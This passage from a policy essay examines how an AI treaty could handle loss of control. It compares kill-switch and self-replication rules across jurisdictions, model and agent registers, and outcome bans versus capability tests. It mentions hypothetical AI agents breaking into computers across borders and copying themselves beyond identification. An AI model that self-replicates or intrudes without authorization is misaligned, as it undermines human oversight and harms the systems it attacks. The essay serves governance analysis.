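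Its most useful example for treaty drafters is how four governments deal with loss of control. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously. An assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. These are roughly, in order, a ban on behavior, a rule for systems, a rule for each action and a duty on companies. All four governments could say that they already prohibit loss of control, but no two of their rules share a threshold or trigger.

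### From a law to a treaty

Governments have ways to enforce their domestic laws. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a provider, California can sue OpenAI, and Chinese officials can test a chatbot before its launch. A treaty binds states, which may have no regulator with such powers or may not want to use them against a national champion. A treaty also raises the question of when a state is responsible for an intrusion that a company's AI agent commits across a border, which the three laws did not have to answer.

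Legal terms also transfer badly. Because the EU and China use "provider" differently, a treaty that required "providers" to prevent intrusions without defining the term would put the duty on different companies in each. As a US state, California can't join a treaty, so its term "frontier developer" would enter international law only if the federal government introduced it.

Negotiators can probably learn most from the questions the laws' drafters had to answer and the mistakes they made. Even if negotiators don't adopt the one-third rule, they can learn from it that somebody will train a model just below the threshold.

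To help enforce such a treaty, the IDAIS scientists proposed that countries open their markets only to products from states whose domestic rules an international audit had found to meet global standards. Each state could keep its own legal categories as long as auditors accepted the resulting rules. But auditors would need a common test for whether a Chinese filing and a Californian safety framework provide the same protection, and the two don't currently cover the same companies.

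### Registers of models and agents

A register of advanced models could let states discuss the same models before agreeing on how to regulate them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) supports a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would have to disclose a model's size, training compute and data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any evaluation, and the disclosures would stay confidential. Hadfield argues that a government can't regulate what it can't see, so the threshold for registration marks the point beyond which the government lacks knowledge of models, which may be well before they become dangerous.

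Commercial buyers would also have to check the register or face penalties, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. The Brazilian bank could not use the security company's agent unless the model behind it was registered in Brazil. If another developer reported a dangerous ability, the government could suspend the registration of similar models, and buyers would have to stop using them. Foreign developers would therefore have a reason to comply even if Brazil had no power over their offices.

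This off-switch works through customers, so it does little about a model that only its developer uses. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a model internally should have to check the register, and a criminal with downloaded weights would not check it. The register would also need a rule for modified models. If each fine-tuned version needed its own entry, the register would fill with near-duplicates, but if none did, the Indian company's hacking agent could run under the Canadian developer's registration.

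Hadfield also proposes registration and identification for autonomous agents. This would help most with the ban on what instances do, because the payroll company could look up the copy that logged in and find that the bank was running it. An agent built for crime would carry a false identity or none, though computers could be programmed to refuse agents without a valid one. The register would also have to handle agents that copy themselves. If a thousand copies shared one entry, investigators couldn't tell from it which copy did the damage, but separate entries would be useless to almost anyone if each lasted only twenty minutes.

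### The case for naming only an outcome

Some negotiators may conclude that a treaty should not specify whether countries must regulate models, systems or companies. It would prohibit AI from breaking into computers without authorization, and each country would decide which of the three to regulate. The EU could keep its product rules, and China could keep its filing requirements. The Global Call already expects governments to translate an agreement into domestic law, and the Council of Europe's convention gives its Parties much the same freedom in how they regulate private companies.

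Broad bans on outcomes are diplomatically convenient, but they also have practical advantages over detailed technical definitions. Technical categories age quickly. Legislators had to add the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models before the law was finished, and a treaty is usually much harder to amend. Companies can also use subsidiaries and fine-tuned copies of models to avoid falling under a detailed definition, and a broad ban on the result leaves them less room to do so.

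An outcome usually becomes visible only after the harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* makes this point about outcome bans, which rely on incident reports and liability, while a capability can be tested before release. Inspectors also need something to measure. The Global Call cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared stockpiles. A tonne of nerve agent is the same in every country. A red line such as "no AI intrusions" gives inspectors no stockpile to weigh, and a government could truthfully report finding no intrusions because it never looked for them.

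A treaty could draw on both sides by stating the ban as an outcome and requiring each government to declare what its law applies the ban to, who is responsible for internal use, and when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible. The Council of Europe's convention already uses declarations for its rules on private companies. If China declared that its law covered public services, for example, other states could ask about unreleased models. A declaration wouldn't close that gap in coverage, but it would make the gap hard to deny later.

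How much freedom a treaty leaves governments should depend on whether the harm can be repaired. After most cyber intrusions, a company can change its passwords, restore its files and claim damages, so banning the outcome might be enough if reporting is good. If an AI helps somebody release a pathogen, finding out who was responsible won't undo the harm. For that red line, a treaty would have to specify what inspectors test beforehand, and they can only test a particular model or system.
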